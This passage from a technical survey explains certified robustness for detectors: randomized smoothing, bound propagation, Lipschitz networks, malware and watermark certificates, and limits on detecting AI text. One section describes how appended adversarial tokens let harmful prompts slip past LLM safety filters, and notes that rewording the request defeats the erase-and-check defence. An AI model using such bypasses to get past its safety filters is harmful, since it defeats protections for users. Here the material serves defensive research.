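3. For the winning verdict to have probability $p$ on the original cloud, this plane must lie at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$.
4. After the move, the winning verdict has probability $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$. This falls to one half when the centre of the cloud reaches the plane, so any shorter move leaves the majority intact.

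The argument requires no assumptions about how $f$ works, so it applies to networks of any size and design. If only $p$ is known about $f$, no larger radius can be proved, because for any alteration longer than the radius, some detector with the same $p$ would change its vote.

The certificate applies only to $g$, so a developer who certifies $g$ and then sells the faster $f$ has not proved that the product is robust. The two detectors also make different errors, so the developer has to measure the false-positive rate of $g$ separately.

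### What a vote can prove, and what it costs

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the developer estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower bound on $p$ in the formula. The usual practice is to draw 100,000 copies and allow an error probability of 0.001, according to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024).

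The best case is a unanimous vote. By the same reasoning as for 300 failed attacks, $n$ identical verdicts give a lower bound on $p$ of $\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the error probability. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.001$:

| Noisy copies, all with the same verdict | Lower bound on $p$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 2.17 |

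At this noise level, 100,000 copies of an image can't prove a radius above 1.91, even if the detector gives the same answer on all of them. Using ten times as many copies raises that limit by only 0.26. Extra copies help even less when the answers differ. If 99% of 100,000 copies agree, the provable radius is about 1.1, and if the true share is 99%, no number of further copies would raise it above 1.16.

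More noise gives a larger radius for the same majority, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. The 2019 results in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, show the trade-off:

| $L_2$ budget | Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
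| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

These classifiers identify objects such as dogs and cars, which people can see even in very noisy images. A detector of synthetic images may depend on much fainter traces left by the generator, so it could lose more accuracy at the same $\sigma$.

The error probability of 0.001 applies to each image separately, so an average of up to ten in 10,000 certificates could overstate the radius. A developer can reduce this risk by drawing more copies or accepting smaller radii.

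The main burden of certification is computing time. Gao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing*, measured 12.89 seconds to certify a picture of 32 by 32 pixels and 88.33 seconds for one of 256 by 256. Their networks are unusually slow because they apply one layer repeatedly until its output settles. Starting each noisy copy from the settled output of the previous one made certification up to seven times faster. But the votes were no longer independent, so Gao and colleagues had to rerun some copies in the normal way, estimate how many votes the shortcut had changed, and subtract them.

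Many of the 100,000 copies are often unnecessary. For example, if the first few votes are split evenly, the image is unlikely to get a useful radius. But a developer can't check the result after every copy and stop when it looks good, because each check adds another chance of being wrong. Voráček solves this with a sequence of confidence intervals that all hold at the same time with the chosen probability, so the developer can stop as soon as the answer is clear without weakening the guarantee.

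### Bound propagation: the range of possible scores

Smoothing uses only the detector's outputs, while bound propagation uses the network's parameters to calculate a range that must contain the score of every permitted input.

Suppose a tiny detector has two inputs and flags whenever this score is positive:

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) - 0.5$$

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. At the input (0.6, 0.3), the score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the detector flags it. Now let an attacker change each input by up to 0.1:

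1. The first input lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the second between 0.2 and 0.4.
2. The value of $2x_1 - x_2$ is therefore at least 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 and at most 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2.
3. Both limits are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
4. The score lies between 0.1 and 0.7. It is always positive, so no permitted change evades the detector.

This calculation is a certificate that holds with certainty. If the attacker may change each input by up to 0.2, the same steps give a range from −0.2 to 1.0, so there is no certificate. An attack does exist in this case, because the input (0.4, 0.5) has a score of −0.2.

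In larger networks, the calculated range may include negative scores only because the method is crude. Adding a second component to the tiny detector could change its score to $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$. With changes of up to 0.1 around (0.6, 0.3), the first term is at least 0.6 and the second at most 0.7, so the calculation gives a lower limit of −0.1. But the first term is 0.6 only when $x_1$ is 0.5, and the second is 0.7 only when $x_1$ is 0.7, so no single input produces both. The score equals $x_1 - x_2$ throughout this region and never drops below 0.1, so the detector is robust here even though the interval calculation can't prove it.

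Every layer can add more of these impossible combinations. Gao and colleagues point out that the errors accumulate, and that for deep networks the radius provable with intervals may be close to zero.

Better methods track how each value depends on the inputs by bounding it between two linear formulas instead of two numbers. In this example, they would find $x_1 - x_2$. But when the number entering a ReLU may be negative or positive, no single straight line can match the bend in the ReLU's graph, so the bounds remain somewhat loose.

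### Branch-and-bound and the limits of exact proof

Branch-and-bound removes this looseness by splitting the problem at the bend. Suppose a score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - z + 0.5$ and $z$ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Simple intervals put ReLU between 0 and 1 and $-z$ between −1 and 1, so the lower limit is −0.5. Splitting gives two easy cases:

- If $z$ is zero or positive, ReLU leaves it unchanged, the two terms cancel, and the score is exactly 0.5.
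- If $z$ is negative, ReLU returns zero, and the score is $0.5 - z$, which is more than 0.5.

The score is positive in both cases, so the proof is complete. For a real network, the program calculates bounds for each case, discards those it proves safe and splits the rest again. It stops when no cases remain, when it finds an attack, or when time runs out.

With enough time, splitting gives the exact answer, but each split can double the number of cases. Thirty undecided ReLUs allow about a billion combinations. Good bounds usually eliminate most of these early, but no known method guarantees this for every network.

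Proving robustness is hard in the worst case because neural networks can represent logical formulas. If $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, then $1-a$ means "not $a$", and $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ means "$a$ and $b$", since it is 1 only when both are 1. These two operations can express any logical formula. A network can therefore be built so that an attack on it exists only if some choice of true and false satisfies a given formula. Finding such a choice is the classic NP-complete problem. A proposed solution is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Many particular networks are still much easier to verify than the worst case.

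### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP, an annual international competition, compares these tools for verifying neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. Each task consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The time limits in a set of tasks may total at most six hours, which allows an average of 3.6 minutes per task in a set of 100.

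A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earns none if it returns no answer, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The large penalty makes sense because a verifier that sometimes "proves" false statements is worse than one that often fails to answer.

α,β-CROWN won. It combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. It adjusts the slopes of its linear formulas to make the bounds as tight as possible, and it carries the conditions from each split into the next calculation. Vibecheck came second and PyRAT third. The tasks include a vision transformer and a 16-layer image classifier, so the tools can now handle more than toy networks. But each task covers a limited set of inputs, and a proof that a network is robust on one image doesn't show that it is robust on another.

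The organisers also had to change how they check counterexamples. In earlier years, they allowed small numerical errors in the stated limits, so one tool could correctly prove that no attack existed within a budget of 0.1, another could submit an attack that slightly exceeded that budget, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026, the altered input had to lie strictly within the budget. If a tool met this rule but the network's output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, it still received its points, though the result could not be used against a tool that claimed a proof.

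### Training networks that can be verified

Even a good verifier fails on most networks unless their developers trained them with verification in mind. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares two ways of training the same seven-layer network. "Teachers" learned from images altered by an attack. "Students" learned from both attacks and interval bounds while imitating the teacher's internal representation of each image. The verifier had up to 600 seconds per image.

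| Images and $L_\infty$ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy, first 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| | Student | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| | Student | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | Teacher | 40.3% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| | Student | 28.2% | 17.9% | 5.6% |

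CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At 2/255, the student's clean accuracy falls by 6.7 points and its accuracy under attack falls by 2.6 points, while its certified accuracy rises from almost zero to 64.4%. At 8/255, its clean accuracy falls by 23 points. A developer who wants a proof may therefore have to accept a detector that makes many more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

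Certified training penalises the worst score that the bounds allow, where normal training penalises a wrong score on the actual image, so the network learns parameters that keep the range of possible scores narrow. Surprisingly, the loosest bounds are the most useful for this, because they give training a smoother target. But if they are the only target, accuracy suffers badly. The better methods use a weighted average of the score on an attacked image and the worst score that the bounds allow, with a weight that the developer can adjust.

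Certified figures from only 500 images may not represent the full test set. On the complete ImageNet test set, the student method certified 14.1% on average over six runs, two and a half times the 5.6% in the table, which comes from the first 500 images. This gap is too large for chance, so those 500 images must be unusually difficult. The difference between teacher and student on CIFAR-10 is large enough that this problem hardly affects it.

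### Lipschitz networks: a limit on how fast the score can change

If a detector's score can't change quickly, a score far from the threshold is safe from small alterations. A score function $s$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ if, for any two inputs,

$$|s(x) - s(x')| \le K\,\|x - x'\|.$$

To change the verdict, an attacker has to move the score all the way to the threshold $t$. This takes an alteration of size at least

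$$\frac{|s(x) - t|}{K},$$

which is the certified radius.

For the tiny detector $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) - 0.5$, changing each input by at most $\epsilon$ changes the score by at most $3\epsilon$, so $K = 3$. The score at (0.6, 0.3) is 0.4, so the radius there is 0.4/3, or about 0.133. This agrees with the interval calculation, which proved robustness for changes of 0.1 but not for 0.2.

In this formula, the certified radius also depends on the operating threshold. Suppose $K = 1$ and a synthetic image scores 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5 its certified radius is 0.4, but raising the threshold to 0.8 to avoid false alarms reduces the radius to 0.1. For a genuine image that scores 0.3, the same change increases the radius from 0.2 to 0.5. No single threshold can therefore maximise protection against both evasion and induced false alarms.

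A large margin does not prove robustness if the network's Lipschitz constant is unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of this work, compares two classifiers on the same small photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 over the next class, but an alteration of about 0.07 reduced it to zero. A Lipschitz network was certified against any alteration smaller than about 0.24.

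Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives an upper limit on the constant of the whole network. This product is easy to calculate but often far too high. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together they leave both inputs unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such layers, the product would be 1,024 and the certified radius would be too small to be of much use.

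Researchers therefore build networks from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing any lengths. Each layer then has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so the product of these constants is also 1. Researchers can keep the matrices orthogonal during training in several ways. A penalty can push them towards orthogonality, though they may end up only approximately orthogonal. A formula can turn any set of parameters into an exactly orthogonal matrix, but this adds computation to every training step. The training procedure can also move directly from one orthogonal matrix to another.

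*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the last approach. Each training step multiplies a matrix by a small rotation. Calculating the exact rotation takes a lot of computation, but large networks learn in such small steps that a short approximation is enough if the accumulated errors are corrected regularly. The network also has to combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, which image classifiers normally do with convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a single channel with wrap-around edges, the only convolutions that preserve all distances are those that shift the image, possibly with a change of sign. They therefore use shifts instead.

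Most earlier Lipschitz networks had no more than 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. LipNeXt uses one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and still improves with size. At an $L_2$ budget of 1, it raises certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models.

A Lipschitz network also provides a certificate with every verdict, in a single pass and without sampling. An identity-check service could send every face image with a small certified radius to a human examiner. But unlike smoothing, this approach has difficulty with transformers, the networks behind most text detectors and many image detectors, because their core component, the standard attention layer, has no finite Lipschitz constant. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

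The two approaches are closely related because both rely on a Lipschitz bound. Smoothing produces a quantity, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, whose Lipschitz constant is at most $1/\sigma$ for any original detector. The vote is tied when this quantity is zero, so dividing it by $1/\sigma$ gives the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Smoothing gets its bound from the noise rather than from the network's design, so it needs a large sample to estimate $p$.

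### How much can be certified in 2026?

The best method depends on the kind of change the attacker may make. Bound propagation and branch-and-bound are mostly used for $L_\infty$ budgets, while smoothing and Lipschitz networks work best for $L_2$. The table shows representative results for the verified networks on complete test sets. Its smoothing figures are those collected in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026).

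| Method | Images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma's students | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$ 2/255 | 81.6% | 64.4% |
| De Palma's students | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 55.2% | 35.1% |
| De Palma's students | ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | $L_\infty$ 1/255 | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| Smoothing with attacks in training | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ 0.25 | 86.2% | 81.0% |
| Smoothing with attacks in training | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ 1.0 | 86.2% | 34.8% |
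| Smoothing with several networks | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ 1.0 | 72.6% | 39.5% |

On full-size ImageNet pictures, the certified accuracy of smoothing has risen since 2019 from 37% to 67% at an $L_2$ budget of 1.0, and from 19% to 42% at 2.0. The best method, DensePure, removes the noise before classification with a diffusion model, the technology behind many image generators. It takes about 36 minutes per image, while ordinary smoothing took three minutes in the same comparison. Even at three minutes, a platform would need about 2,100 machines running continuously to certify a million images a day. It would more likely certify a test set and use fewer votes per image in daily use.

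Emmanouilidis and colleagues report that their method reaches 90.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 78.2% certified accuracy at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, compared with 60.2% for the best smoothing result in their table at that budget. Their method fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class in the internal representation of a pretrained network and derives a radius from the distance to these distributions. Translating this radius back to the original image requires the network's Lipschitz constant near that image, which they only estimate. If the estimate is too low, the radius is too large. Unlike the other certified figures, the 78.2% is therefore not a proven lower bound on robust accuracy, although it may be close to the true value.

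None of these classifiers is a detector, and their certified budgets are small compared with attack benchmarks' budgets. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If an attacker changes each of them by $\epsilon$, the $L_2$ distance is $\epsilon\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about $388\,\epsilon$. An $L_2$ certificate of 2.0 therefore covers changing every value by at most about 1.3 of the 255 colour steps. The smallest budget in RAID-Image is 8 steps, and the most successful forgers in the ImageCLEF contest needed only 2.

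A limit on colour values has no meaning for text and files, so the proofs need a different measure of distance. Brau and colleagues describe a Lipschitz certificate for text that counts the edits an attacker would have to make. Researchers have also adapted smoothing to program bytes, file chunks and watermarks.

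## What has been proved about real detectors?

Most certificates for detectors concern malware. A program is a long string of bytes, and an attacker can insert, delete or overwrite bytes as long as the program still runs. Limits like those for colour values do not work for programs, because inserting one byte at the start of a file shifts every later byte by one place and so changes the byte at nearly every position.

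### Random deletion

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures changes by edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one file into another. RS-Del is a form of smoothing that deletes bytes, whereas the image version adds noise. It makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte in each copy with a fixed probability, such as 99.5%, runs an ordinary detector on what is left, and takes a vote among the verdicts. In these tests the detector was MalConv, a well-known neural network that reads raw bytes.

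Deletion alone turns out to protect against all three kinds of edit. Suppose the deletion probability is $q$ and the attacker overwrites $r$ bytes:

1. In a share $q^r$ of the copies, all the overwritten bytes are gone. These copies are the same as if the attacker had done nothing.
2. The other copies, a share of $1-q^r$, might all change their vote.
3. If a share $p$ of the copies voted "malicious" before the attack, at least $p-(1-q^r)$ still do.

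For $q = 0.995$ and 128 overwritten bytes, $q^r$ is 0.526. If 98% of the copies were classified as "malicious" before the overwriting, at least 50.6% still are afterwards, so the verdict does not change. The same bound holds for 128 inserted or deleted bytes.

The formula also limits what RS-Del can prove. Even after a unanimous vote, $q^r$ has to be at least one half, which allows 138 bytes at this deletion rate. The median certified distance in the tests was 137, so a better network would hardly help. Only more deletion would, and it eventually ruins the detector:

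| Bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Median certified distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MalConv) | 98.9% | – |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

On a collection of public malware samples, RS-Del's certified accuracy was 91% at a distance of 128 bytes. On files from the scanning service VirusTotal, RS-Del reduced clean accuracy much more, from 98.9% to 86.9% when it deleted 99% of the bytes.

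A developer can get larger certified distances for malware by lowering the share of votes needed to flag a file. Huang and colleagues raised the median certified distance for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes this way without losing accuracy. Their formula implies that about 5% of the votes were then enough to flag a file, and that the certified distance for harmless files was at most 11 bytes. That seems a sensible tradeoff for a malware scanner, where evasion is the main worry.

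Whether 128 bytes is a lot depends on the attack. In a sample of files, 83% of the matches produced by one set of scanning rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could avoid most of those matches by editing fewer than 128 bytes. But the median certified distance of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a file. Huang and colleagues also ran six published attacks without limiting the number of edits, and four of them changed the files far more than any certificate covers. RS-Del withstood four of the six better than ordinary MalConv did, which is useful evidence but not proof.

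### Letting chunks of the file vote

*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) presents a certificate for larger changes. Its detector cuts the file into chunks of, say, 512 bytes, classifies each chunk separately and takes the majority result, counting a tie as malicious. The method relies on the fact that one continuous block of altered bytes overlaps only a few chunks. For example, a block of 5,632 bytes is as long as 11 chunks and can overlap at most 12.

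Suppose a file has 100 chunks, of which 70 vote "malicious" and 30 vote "harmless", a margin of 40. Each vote that an attacker flips reduces the margin by 2, so an attacker who controls 12 chunks can reduce it by at most 24. At worst, the vote is 58 to 42 and the detector still flags the program. There is no sampling error, because the detector looks at every chunk.

Inserted content does less harm than overwritten content because it adds votes without removing any. Twelve new chunks that all vote "harmless" make the result 70 to 42. This holds only if the original chunks stay unchanged, so the detector first pads the header and each section of the program to a whole number of chunks. Content inserted between two sections then leaves the chunks on both sides intact. The padding does not stop content inserted in the middle of a section from shifting the rest of that section.

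With MalConv and chunks of 512 bytes, clean accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 97.0% for the ordinary version. The certified accuracy depends on the size of the altered block relative to the file:

| Size of the block | Certified accuracy, overwritten | Certified accuracy, inserted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the file | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
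| 90% | 0% | 43.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The small loss of clean accuracy may be a slight underestimate. Another network, AvastConv, lost 2.5 percentage points on the test files but 11.5 on the validation files.

These certificates cover far bigger changes than RS-Del's, but only if the changes are in one place. Twenty alterations of a few bytes each, scattered through the file, count as up to 40 chunks, twice as many as a margin of 40 allows. RS-Del could cover the same alterations if they totaled no more than about 137 bytes. So the two certificates suit different attackers, and probably neither covers someone who rewrites instructions throughout a large program.

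Gibert and colleagues also compared the methods under attack, combining several ways of inserting content into 500 malicious files and optimising the inserted bytes. MalConv caught 33% of the modified files without any protection, 66% with RS-Del and 85.2% with voting chunks, and the certificates guaranteed detection of 81.6%. The 66% may be weak evidence of how well RS-Del works, because they set it to delete 3% of the bytes, whereas its inventors deleted 90% to 99.9%. At a deletion rate of 3%, a majority vote can't certify a file against even one changed byte.

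### Do malware authors stay within these limits?

Attackers probably won't keep their changes small if adding content has no drawback for them. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, argue that limiting the size of a change is the wrong idea for malware. A forged picture has to look right to a person, but nobody looks at the bytes of a program, and off-the-shelf tools can add sections to one automatically. An attacker can beat a detector that takes a vote among chunks of a file by doubling the file's size. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge this, and their detector's accuracy dropped considerably when they injected as much harmless content as there was original program. They only used files of up to one megabyte, so adding one megabyte would always have been enough to double the size.

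Gimenez and colleagues limit the kind of change instead. They choose features that the attacker can only increase, such as the number of sections or of imported functions, and a detector whose score never falls when a feature rises. Such a detector is called monotone. If $\phi(P)$ stands for the features of a program $P$, $f$ for the score and $P'$ for the program after the attacker has added things to it, then

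$$\phi(P) \le \phi(P') \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(\phi(P)) \le f(\phi(P')).$$

A program that scored above the threshold therefore stays above it, however much the attacker adds.

This is the right sort of guarantee for malware, but it makes detectors much worse at telling malware from harmless programs. Once a monotone detector flags a small malicious program, it has to flag every program whose feature values are all at least as high, and many of those are harmless. Using 40 hand-picked features, a monotone neural network had an AUROC of 0.690, compared with 0.899 for an ordinary one. For gradient-boosted trees, the figures were 0.762 and 0.923. Many buyers would presumably prefer a random forest that had no guarantee but reached 0.946, and eight attacks got only 1.5% of the malware past it.

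The proof also assumes that an attacker can only raise the features' values. But a malware author with the source code can lower one by removing an imported function. Adding content can also lower many standard features, such as the share of a file's readable text made up of a given character. When Gimenez and colleagues used the standard EMBER features, attacks got more than a quarter of the malware past each of their two monotone models.

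The newest of these methods again measures the size of a change, this time in the features. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) turns each program into 2,381 EMBER features and makes 50 noisy copies of them. Each copy has a fifth of the feature groups set to zero and Gaussian noise added to a tenth of the features in the remaining groups. The vote over these copies had a clean accuracy of 99.81%, compared with 99.75% for the ordinary detector. The paper reports certified radii of up to about 0.3 but no certified accuracy. If the features are plain counts, a radius of 0.3 is very small, because adding a single section would change the number of sections by 1.

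The proof has a more serious problem. Giri and colleagues calculate the radius as $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the formula for ordinary smoothing, which assumes noise on every value. But in their method, a given feature gets noise in only 8% of the copies, is zero in 20%, and is unchanged in the other 72%.

Suppose the detector flags a program when one particular feature is at least 1.00, and a malicious program has exactly 1.00. All the copies that keep the feature unchanged vote "malicious", and so do half of the copies with noise added to it, for a total of 76% of the votes. At a noise level of 0.3, the formula gives a radius of 0.21. But if an attacker lowers the feature to 0.99, a change well within that radius, all the unchanged copies switch their votes at once and the program passes. The model in this study consists of decision trees, which make this kind of sharp cut, so the radii should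 not count as guarantees without a new proof.

The attack tests give little evidence that smoothing helps against real attackers. Giri and colleagues used a program to change the malware's instructions but not its behaviour. The ordinary detector still caught 99.80% of it, and the smoothed detector caught 99.86%. The detectors differed clearly only when the researchers also added random noise to the features, which no attacker trying to evade a detector would choose to do.

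### Watermarks on images

Watermark detectors are easier to certify than other detectors of synthetic images because the developer chooses the signal. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that hides 30 bits in an image and flags any image from which the detector reads at least 25 of them (83%) correctly. If the bits it reads from an unmarked image were coin flips, it would flag about 1.6 in 10,000 unmarked images.

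An attacker can try to remove the watermark from a synthetic image, or to forge it on a genuine one, for example so that people dismiss a real news photograph as fake. The certificate covers both. The detector makes 10,000 noisy copies of the image, counts the correct bits in each and takes the median. By the same argument as for ordinary smoothing, an alteration smaller than $R$ can move this median only so far:

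$$Q\big(\Phi(-R/\sigma)\big) \;\le\; \text{median after the attack} \;\le\; Q\big(\Phi(R/\sigma)\big)$$

$Q(u)$ is the number of correct bits that a share $u$ of the original image's copies do not exceed, so $Q(0.5)$ is the median before the attack. With noise level $\sigma = 0.1$ and an alteration of $L_2$ size 0.1, the limits are roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles. If more than 84% of a marked image's copies have 25 or more correct bits, no alteration of this size can remove the watermark. If more than 84% of an unmarked image's copies have 24 or fewer, no alteration of this size can forge the watermark. For an alteration of size 0.2, the required share rises to about 98%.

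Jiang and colleagues report the certified share of missed watermarks separately from the certified share of false alarms. Anyone setting a threshold needs both figures, because lowering it reduces missed watermarks but increases false alarms. The researchers also found that taking the median of the counts gives better guarantees than voting on each bit separately, because errors in different bits tend to occur together.

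The guarantees cover only tiny changes, though. With 10,000 copies, an error probability of 0.001 and $\sigma = 0.1$, the method can't certify changes with an $L_2$ size above about 0.32. The test images had 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 colour values. A change of size 0.32 spread evenly over an image alters each value by less than half a colour step, while the smallest budget in RAID-Image is 8 steps. Rotating an image slightly or shifting it by a pixel produces a far larger $L_2$ change, even if nobody notices.

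In practice, the smoothed detector withstands more than has been proved. When Jiang and colleagues compressed watermarked images more and more heavily, the ordinary detector eventually missed a quarter of them, while the smoothed detector missed almost none. But an attack that repeatedly queried the detector, with no limit on how much it could alter the images, still removed every watermark, although smoothing forced it to alter them more.

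### Watermarks in text

A text watermark usually works by favouring certain words. While the language model is writing, a second program marks some of the candidates for the next token (a word or part of a word) as "green" and makes them more likely. A text with unusually many green tokens probably came from that model.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Robust Watermark For Large Language Models*, trained a neural network to recognise such texts and smoothed it. They can't add noise to words, so they add it to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. They also shuffle the words. This gives two certified radii, one for changes to the embeddings and one for changes to the word order.

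About 80% of the texts had an embedding radius above 20. Feng and colleagues equate this with replacing 44 tokens at random, a large share of the roughly 200 in each text. But 44 is an average, and an attacker doesn't have to pick words at random. If $n$ replacements each move an embedding by a distance $d$, the total distance is $d\sqrt{n}$. Most pairs of tokens are up to 4 apart, and 25 replacements at that distance are enough to reach 20.

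The theorem keeps the number of tokens fixed, so its guarantee isn't an edit distance and doesn't directly cover an attacker who inserts or deletes words, which is a very common way to edit. The theorem also gives no control over false alarms. Feng and colleagues could not set this detector to a chosen FPR, although they could do so for two other watermarks. Its FPR was about 1% on unaltered texts but up to 5.4% in the paraphrasing tests.

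Paraphrasing changes most of the words and usually their number, so the certificate does little to protect against it. When GPT-3.5 rewrote texts from the language model LLaMA, the share that the certified detector caught fell from 99.4% to 69.8%. The two uncertified watermarks did about as well, with 72.5% and 70.1% at the same FPR. On texts from GPT-2, an older model, the certified detector did better than both. Smoothing may make a watermark somewhat more robust in general, but these results are too mixed to show that the certificate is responsible.

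### Filters for harmful prompts

Some detectors check what people ask a language model to do. Attackers can get a harmful request past such a filter by appending a string of odd-looking tokens to it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed a defence called erase-and-check, and the proof is unusually simple:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
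2. Erase the last token and run it again, then the last two, and so on up to a limit of $d$ tokens.
3. Flag the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

If the attacker appended at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions is the original request. A filter that recognises the original therefore catches the attacked prompt too, whatever the extra tokens are. The certified detection rate is the rate at which the filter catches harmful requests when nobody attacks it. The method adds no noise, and the guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the network.

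The number of times the filter has to run depends on where the attacker may put the tokens. If the attacker can add up to 20 tokens at the end, the filter has to run 21 times. If the attacker can insert a block of up to 20 tokens anywhere and the resulting prompt has 100 tokens, there are 1,811 versions to check. If the tokens can be scattered through that prompt, allowing for up to three requires checking 166,751 versions, and allowing for up to 20 requires more than $10^{20}$. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only some of the versions, which is faster but loses the guarantee.

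The other drawback is false alarms, because a harmless prompt now has many chances to be flagged. With an FPR of 1% on each of 21 independent versions, the overall rate would be 19%. The real rate is probably lower because the versions are very similar, but shortening a harmless prompt can also make it look harmful. For example, "How do I kill a process on my computer?" becomes "How do I kill" when the last five words are erased.

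The certificate applies only when the attacker leaves the harmful request intact and appends tokens to it. If the attacker rewords the request instead, erasing tokens won't recover the original.

### Detectors without a watermark

No certificate of practical size appears to exist for detectors that must recognise machine-written text or deepfakes without a watermark. Smoothing would work in principle for images, but it would cover only small attack budgets and might reduce accuracy, as described earlier.

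RS-Del applies to any sequence, including words, but it is hard to use on text because so few words remain after deletion. The synonym attack that Shill and Nandi ran replaced about a fifth of the words, which would be 100 words in a 500-word essay. Certifying 100 substitutions requires a deletion rate of at least 99.3%, even if the vote is unanimous, so the detector would have to recognise a machine's style from three or four random words. A malware detector that deletes 99.5% of a one-megabyte file still has 5,000 bytes to examine.

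### A proof that detection must fail

By contrast, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, prove a limit on how good any text detector can be. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference, over all collections of texts, between the probability that a machine text belongs to the collection and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if machines write exactly as people do and 1 if no text could come from both.

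The texts that a detector flags are also a collection, so its TPR can't exceed its FPR by more than TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector with an FPR of 1% catches at most 21% of machine texts. AUROC is the average TPR over all values of the FPR from 0 to 1, which gives

$$\text{AUROC} \;\le\; \int_0^1 \min(x+\mathrm{TV},\,1)\,dx \;=\; \frac12 + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

When the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that language models will write more and more like people, so TV will shrink and detection will become unreliable.

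The bound is mathematically sound, but nobody can calculate TV for real texts, so it doesn't give the limit for any actual detector. It does, however, let us estimate TV from a detector's results, because if a detector has an AUROC of $A$, TV must be at least $1-\sqrt{2(1-A)}$. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.854 on Shill and Nandi's clean texts from RAID-Text, so, apart from sampling error, TV was at least 0.46 for those texts. They are from 2024, and the figure may be lower for newer models.

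Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that even a small difference is enough if the detector sees more text. Suppose 60% of machine texts have some trait and only 40% of human texts do. A detector that flags single texts with the trait is nearly useless. But if it looks at 100 texts from one account and flags the account when more than half have the trait, it catches about 97% of the machine accounts and wrongly flags about 2% of the human ones. In general, if $\mathrm{TV}_n$ is the distance for collections of $n$ independent texts,

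$$\mathrm{TV}_n \;\ge\; 1 - 2e^{-n\,\mathrm{TV}^2/2}.$$

For a TV of 0.2 and 200 texts, this is at least 0.96.

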